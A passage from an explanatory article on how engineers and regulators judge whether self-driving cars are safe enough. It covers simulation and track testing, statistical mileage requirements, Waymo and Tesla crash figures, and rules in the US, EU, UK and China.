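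### Replay, simulation and the track

In replay, engineers run new software on recorded sensor data. The images are real, and a company can repeat thousands of encounters overnight. But if the new software would have braked earlier than the recorded car did, the following frames still show the car approaching at the old speed. Replay is therefore better suited to checking whether the system detected a pedestrian by 36 metres than whether the car would have stopped. It also cannot fully test a change to the camera's exposure, because the file lacks any detail the camera missed at the original setting.

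In simulation, the car's actions can change what happens next. One method rebuilds a recorded street in 3D, but the images break down when the simulated car strays far from the recorded route (Waymo, 2026). Waymo's newer simulator generates camera and lidar data using a model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Engineers can change the time of day or the weather with a written instruction, or add an elephant or a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. NVIDIA describes a similar system that can generate the view from a right turn that the recorded car never made.

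With such a tool, the company could move the sun behind a pedestrian in thousands of recorded scenes. But the images may look convincing to people and still differ from what a real camera would produce. A generator may produce a plausible sunset without reproducing how a particular sensor saturates or how its lens scatters light. It may also make the pedestrian easier to see than in reality, because most pedestrians in its training videos were easy to see.

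To check whether a simulation is realistic, engineers can simulate encounters that they have also recorded on the road. If the system misses 12 of 300 real encounters but only 4 of the simulated copies, the simulation is too easy. Even if it misses 12 of each, they should check that these are the same 12. If they aren't, the simulator and the road are causing different failures, and a fix that works in one may not help in the other.

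Waymo says that its driving software, its simulator and the "Critic" that evaluates the driving all derive from one foundation model, so all three could share a weakness. If the model represents backlit pedestrians poorly, the simulator might seldom produce realistic ones and the Critic might not detect when the car misses them. Waymo presents the shared model as a strength, because improving it helps all three. It also writes that no amount of simulation can replace the experience of driving without a human. Such driving could reveal some shared weaknesses that simulation misses.

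Engineers can also use simulation to search for unknown dangers. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a system that uses AI to write layouts for a simulated space and records any in which the vehicle breaks a safety limit, so that engineers can repeat the failure. The layouts are simple grid positions, which suits problems such as hidden objects and narrow gaps. This kind of search would not discover that low sun is a problem, because the layouts do not include glare.

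A track test uses a real camera, real sunlight and real brakes, but it is slow. In much of Europe and the United States, the sun takes roughly an hour to sink from 15 to 5 degrees above the horizon. At three minutes a run, that allows about 20 runs on a clear evening, so 299 runs would take 15 evenings, all against the same background. Developers can also tune a system to a standard test, knowingly or not, which may be why one car failed when the dummy wore reflective strips in the insurance institute's night tests. Testers can make tuning harder by varying the dummies' clothes, sizes and movements without announcing the changes in advance.

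### Safety drivers and release in stages

Next, trained drivers supervise the system on public roads. If a driver brakes for a backlit pedestrian, engineers can simulate the encounter without the driver's action to estimate whether the car would have braked a moment later. Favarò and colleagues report that Waymo's predicted collision rate combines real collisions with collisions that occur in these simulations.

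In results from its European programme, Tesla reports that its engineering fleet drove over 793,000 miles in eight countries without a collision caused by FSD, and had a pass rate of 99.7% at crosswalks on fixed test routes. Tesla counts each interaction with a crosswalk as a test, and a crosswalk may be empty, so the pass rate does not show how often the system misses pedestrians. Repeated drives along the same routes are also not independent tests. Tesla's categories for time of day include day, night and twilight, but a sunny afternoon can include drives both towards and away from a low sun. Tesla acknowledges that its studies of customers' cars do not control for lighting or weather.

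The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, checked part of this work before approving FSD (Supervised) in April 2026, after more than 18 months of examination. The Next Web (2026) reports that Tesla completed 4,500 closed-track tests. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority made more than 1,000 test runs of its own, on tracks and public roads, and assessed how Tesla had collected and analysed its data. Independent runs are stronger evidence than a company's own figures, but RDW says commercial confidentiality limits what it can disclose, so outsiders cannot tell how many runs involved low sun.

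A company can limit the harm from a mistake in its tests by releasing the software gradually. Favarò and colleagues describe how Waymo first introduces a new version to part of its fleet, caps the miles it may drive, divides those miles among cities and compares its performance with the predictions. Approval can also exclude some conditions, such as denser fog. To reduce the risk to a backlit pedestrian, a company might first release the system with a lower speed limit for when the sun is low and ahead. At 40 km/h, the distance at which the system must detect the pedestrian falls from 36 to about 20 metres.

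Waymo uses twelve criteria to decide whether to release software, and none is sufficient alone. One compares how well the software and a reference model, such as an unimpaired driver watching the road, avoid collisions. Senior staff review the results, and a safety board decides. A single event has been enough to block a release. The paper gives no numerical targets, so readers can judge whether the method is sensible but not how strict it is.

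A safety case brings the evidence together. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. UL 4600, a standard for products that operate without human supervision, lists the topics that their safety cases must cover. In the example, one claim would be that the car detects backlit pedestrians from at least 36 metres away in at least 99% of encounters. The 299 encounters are the evidence, and the company has to defend both the assumption that they are independent and the estimate of one encounter per 10,000 kilometres.

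A written safety case lets reviewers challenge each step of the argument, but only if they can read it. The *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* confirm that a developer does not have to show the safety case to the public or to any outside party. Waymo assigns its safety case to a separate team from the one that developed the safety methods. This reduces the temptation to look only for confirming evidence, although the team still works for the company.

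### Retesting every version

After retraining a neural network, engineers run a regression test, which compares the old and new versions on the same encounters to find anything that has become worse. They need this test because training the network to detect backlit pedestrians changes weights that it also uses for everything else. If engineers add thousands of pictures of dark figures against the sun, the network may detect more of these figures but also cause the car to brake for dark posts.

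A drop in total misses is not enough to justify releasing an update. Suppose the old version missed 12 of 2,000 recorded encounters and the new one misses 8. The update may have fixed ten misses and introduced six others. If all six are children, the company should not release it. Waymo's school-bus recall, which followed a change to its prediction software, is a real example of an update that made something worse.

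Waymo describes a cycle in which the Critic flags poor driving, engineers generate better alternatives for training, and the simulator tests the result before release. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) quotes the company as saying it uses the same analysis for safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicles that it used for its first driverless service. Tesla also runs a large set of internal scenarios on each FSD release, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Shares Behind-the-Scenes Look at internal FSD Testing Scenarios*.

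Test results for one version of a system may not apply to another version with the same name. RDW warns that the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable, so its approval of the European version is not evidence about the software in American cars.

Repeated testing also makes a pass weaker evidence. A system with a true miss rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-encounter test by luck. If a company tests ten such versions in turn and releases the first that passes, the chance that one will pass is about 40%. Engineers who reuse the same recordings also learn which encounters cause trouble and train the network on similar ones, so the score can improve faster than the system does. The company can keep the old encounters to check for regressions, but it needs new ones, not used in development, to support the claim that the miss rate is below 1%.

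## How much evidence shows that a system is reliable enough, and who decides?

A company that relies on road mileage alone needs hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars kill no more people than human drivers do. The calculation is the same as for the 299 encounters with backlit pedestrians, but it requires more evidence because deaths are far rarer than missed detections. Kalra and Paddock applied this calculation to deaths, injuries and crashes in *Driving to Safety* (2016), written for RAND, an American research organisation.

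### How many miles without a death?

In 2013, 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. A fleet with exactly this death rate would get through one mile without a death with probability *R* = 1 − 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence that its rate is no higher, the same formula as before gives the distance *n* that the fleet has to drive without a death:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(*R*) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

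One hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

A fleet that is twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Allowing one death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, and allowing two raises it to 578 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles.

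*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions of miles, from RAND and others, assume a bell curve, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula above. The distance needed also depends on how much safer the fleet is than human drivers. A fleet five times as safe would have an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths. Billions of miles are needed mainly to prove a small improvement.

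### What an update or a new city does to the record

The formula assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but a software update can change the risk overnight. Waymo's total mileage without a human driver rose from 170.7 million at the end of 2025 to 271.3 million at the end of June 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). At that rate of nearly 4 million miles a week, a software version running on the whole fleet for eight weeks would cover about 31 million miles. Even without a single death, that distance would show only that the version's death rate was below 9.7 per 100 million miles, which is nine times the human rate.

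Waymo pools the miles from all its versions and points out that researchers do the same when they study emergency braking across several manufacturers. Miles from older versions are still useful evidence, because most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. But pooling can hide a bad update. If the newest version accounts for a tenth of the miles and crashes twice as often as the earlier ones, the pooled rate rises by only 10%.

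Moving to a new city raises a similar problem, which insurers handle with a method called credibility weighting:

expected rate = *Z* × local rate + (1 − *Z*) × rate elsewhere,

where *Z* grows from 0 towards 1 as local miles accumulate. Suppose a fleet has 0.7 injury crashes per million miles elsewhere and 1.5 in its first months in a new city. With *Z* = 0.2, the expected rate is 0.86. The method works only if the old cities resemble the new one. Waymo says that none of the cities in its comparison gets much snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about driving in snow.

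### Why accuracy per frame is not reliability

A car going 25 mph with a camera that takes 36 frames a second records about 5,200 frames per mile. The death rate for human driving therefore corresponds to one death in about 480 billion frames. No test of single frames comes close to measuring a rate that low. Frame accuracy also doesn't show whether the system misses an object in many frames in a row.

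Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian in 90% of frames and processes ten frames before the car has to brake. If the misses are independent, it misses the pedestrian in all ten frames with probability 0.1¹⁰, or once in ten billion encounters. Now suppose the detector still has 90% accuracy overall, but misses 1% of pedestrians in every frame, for instance because the sun stays behind them. It then misses the pedestrian in all ten frames in about one encounter in 100, a hundred million times as often. A faster camera would not help, because the detector would miss the same backlit pedestrian in the extra frames too.

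### Hazards too rare for mileage to reveal

Phil Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that rare hazards limit what mileage can prove. Two fleets could each cause one death per 100 million miles for different reasons. One might have a single fault that kills someone once every 100 million miles, while the other has 100 different faults that each kill someone once every 10 billion miles. After 275 million miles, each fleet would have caused about three deaths. Both companies could then truthfully announce that they had fixed every known cause of death. The first fleet's deaths would stop, but the second fleet's death rate would fall by only 3% because 97 faults would remain.

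One reply is that mileage measures the total risk, however many causes it has. If the second fleet drove another 275 million miles, it would again cause about three deaths, and the company would learn that its fixes had achieved little. Waymo similarly argues that its crash rates would be higher if its cars could not handle most of the difficult situations people face. This argument is convincing for hazards the fleet already encounters, but weaker for those that appear later, such as a new kind of vehicle or the first heavy snow.

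Testers can also create hazards on purpose instead of waiting for them. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system, in simulation and on a track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations. Such tests can expose a poor system quickly, but passing them is weaker evidence of safety because the testers may not have thought of the right hazards.

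Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because these crashes all happened to human drivers, they leave out situations that a person would handle easily and a machine would not, such as encounters with the strange objects that perception networks fail on.

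### Waymo's record

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Waymo has since applied the same method to its 271.3 million miles and reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag went off, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

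The 95% reduction implies about three serious crashes, compared with the 58 expected at the human rate. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it has not yet obtained the police report, so a few late reports could change the figure noticeably.

Waymo's mileage almost equals the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but the company does not report fatal crashes separately and says it has driven too few miles to test them statistically. The national fatality rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), reports that human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, excluding motorways. Waymo had none in the study's 50 million miles, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a 33%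 chance of the same result.

Teoh and colleagues compared Waymo's cars with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They kept 22% of the crashes, 64 of which involved a driverless Waymo. The table compares their results with Waymo's own figures for injury crashes, in crashes per million miles.

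| City | Reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (IIHS): Waymo / people | Injury crashes, to June 2026 (Waymo): Waymo / people |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 / 4.63 (76% lower) | 0.56 / 1.95 (71% lower) |
| San Francisco | 1.56 / 2.40 (35% lower) | 0.67 / 6.71 (90% lower) |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 / 4.01 (71% lower) | 0.86 / 2.49 (65% lower) |
| Austin | 3.60 / 3.48 (3% higher) | 0.52 / 3.25 (84% lower) |
| All cities | 1.28 / 4.06 (68% lower) | 0.67 / 3.77 (82% lower) |

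The IIHS figure for Austin comes from only two Waymo crashes. In San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of only 1.27 using police reports from the whole urban area. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to have more crashes, and adds an estimate for unreported injury crashes. The weighting is sensible because a taxi in a city centre faces more danger than a car in a suburb, but it makes the result depend heavily on the benchmark. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

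Empty cars also lower the injury figures. Nearly half of the 64 Waymos had nobody inside. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human-driven ones. Leaving out the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which narrows the gap by about 42%. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

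The human benchmark includes old cars and drunk drivers. In an insurance study of 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than all human drivers and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer cars explain little of the difference. Drunk drivers are harder to remove from the benchmark because nobody records how many miles they drive.

Outsiders can check much of this, since the crash reports are public and Waymo publishes its mileage. However, the company measures the mileage and writes the descriptions of its crashes itself. Jang used an AI model to identify which vehicle struck the other from companies' crash descriptions. In 26 cases, the reported damage suggested that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. The researchers at IIHS may have judged better than the model, but they relied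 on the same kind of text.

### Tesla's figures for Full Self-Driving

Tesla claims that drivers using FSD go seven times as far between crashes as the average American driver. It earlier claimed ten times as far, a figure that also included the older Autopilot system. Reuters (2026) found that Tesla had counted crashes of its own cars only if an airbag went off, but had counted other cars' crashes if a vehicle was towed away, which included many milder crashes. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, redid the ten-times comparison for Reuters using airbag crashes for both groups and got about three times.

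A factor of three would still be impressive, but other differences remain. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have features that prevent crashes. According to Tesla's data, people use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer. Suppose a system drives exactly as well as people do, with 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 in cities. If 80% of its miles are on highways, it averages 0.8 crashes per million miles. People who drive 30% of their miles on highways average 1.55, so the system appears to be almost twice as safe.

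A person supervises FSD at all times and can switch it off before a difficult junction, so Tesla is comparing drivers who have FSD with drivers who do not. Tesla also counts a crash only if FSD was on in the five seconds before it, while federal rules use 30 seconds. Two US senators raised the same objections in a letter to NHTSA in June 2026. Senator Markey's office (2026) adds that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla, so some of the worst crashes may be missing from Tesla's data.

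None of this shows that FSD is more dangerous than driving without it. A fair test would compare the same Tesla models with and without FSD, on the same kinds of road and in similar weather. Only Tesla has the data for this, and it keeps its underlying crash data secret. The company did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. Former employees told Reuters that the distance between driver interventions rose and fell from one update to the next without consistent improvement, but outsiders cannot check that either.

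### Tesla's robotaxis

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a reliable crash rate for its robotaxis. Tesla has to report their crashes to NHTSA, but IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Even the size of Tesla's fleet is disputed. In January 2026 Musk said the company had 500 robotaxis in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, but Reuters reported in May that there were only about 50 in Austin and that the Bay Area service used human drivers. Estimating the mileage from Musk's number could produce a crash rate ten times too low.

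A fleet this small could not prove much anyway. If 50 cars each drive 100 miles a day, they cover 1.8 million miles a year. Human drivers in Austin would have about six police-reported crashes over that distance. A robotaxi fleet that had 20 would clearly be worse than human drivers, but one that had four might just have been lucky. The fleet would need 150 years to drive 275 million miles. Some of the cars also had a safety monitor in the passenger seat, and other people watched remotely, so the record would partly reflect their interventions.

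The next table compares the four sets of evidence.

| | Waymo's own figures | IIHS study of Waymo | Tesla's FSD figures | Tesla's robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | City streets, weighted by area | City streets | Mostly highways | Limited zones in a few Texas cities |
| Crashes counted | Injuries, airbags, serious injuries | Those a reasonable person would report | Airbags for Tesla, tow-aways for others | Reports to NHTSA |
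| Human supervision | None in the car; remote help | None in the car; remote help | Driver at all times | Remote monitors, some in the car |
| Who holds the data | Public, but Waymo measures the mileage | Public reports and Waymo's mileage | Tesla | Tesla has the mileage |

### Why a crash rate does not measure perception

Many crashes have nothing to do with what the car detected. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues kept in their analysis, the Waymo was stationary in 28 and struck the other party in only 11. The researchers thought the Waymo was, or may have been, the main cause of ten crashes, and poor perception could explain only some of those.

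When a car does miss someone, how often it crashes also depends on how it drives:

collisions per encounter = miss rate × share of misses that end in a collision.

Suppose a car fails to detect one pedestrian in 1,000, but drives so slowly that only 1% of these failures end in a collision. A faster car fails to detect one in 10,000, but 10% of its failures end in a collision. Both cars hit one pedestrian in 100,000, although the faster car's perception fails a tenth as often.

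Waymo's most relevant figure for perception is probably its seven pedestrian injury crashes, compared with 93 expected of human drivers. This is strong evidence that the whole system protects pedestrians, but the cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras, so it does not show that cameras alone would be enough.

### Who decides what is safe enough?

A system can be safer than the average driver but less safe than a good one. For example, if careful, sober drivers crash half as often as the average driver, a system that crashes 40% less often than average still crashes more than they do. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars that are slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That argument requires proof that the cars are slightly safer, which takes billions of miles to establish.

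In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. No federal standard specifies how well an automated system must drive, and companies can release one without NHTSA's approval. NHTSA acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls. It does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, and it describes its crash reports as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the reporting system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". In January 2026, Senator Markey introduced a bill that would require mileage reports (Senator Markey's office).

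In California, a company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to deploy them fully. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers. Tesla's Bay Area service has only a chauffeur-type permit, which requires a human driver. The state can also withdraw permission quickly. It suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

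In the European Union, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. Driver assistance falls under UN Regulation 171. Robotics & Automation News (2025) reports that BMW was the first manufacturer in Germany to gain approval under it for a hands-off system, which tracks the driver's eyes. Approval in one country makes it easier to sell the same system in others.

A UN forum adopted two sets of rules for self-driving cars on 24 June 2026. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States and Canada can write into their own law. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years. The other is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. This Regulation is still a draft, although UN News (2026), in *New global rules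 clear the road for driverless vehicles*, expected the rules to take effect in about a month. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The Regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object, although individual countries can opt out.

The UN rules require driving at least as good as a competent human's. But they set no required mileage or other single pass mark, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case with evidence from simulation, tracks and real roads. They must also let auditors examine how they manage safety, record data in every car and keep reporting on performance after release. This is a reasonable response to the RAND calculation, since a new system cannot have hundreds of millions of miles behind it. Kalra and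 Paddock themselves recommended new test methods and rules that adapt as the technology develops. Under this approach, approval depends on how well the authority can judge the manufacturer's argument.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses "careful and competent human drivers" as its standard. Ministers will authorise each type of self-driving vehicle, and a named company will be responsible for how it drives. In 2025 the government said it planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027 and to offer permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

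In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft of a compulsory standard for Level 2 driver-assistance systems, planned to apply from 2027. Cars would have to pass set tests and check that drivers keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. American companies, by contrast, can sell driver assistance on their own certification.
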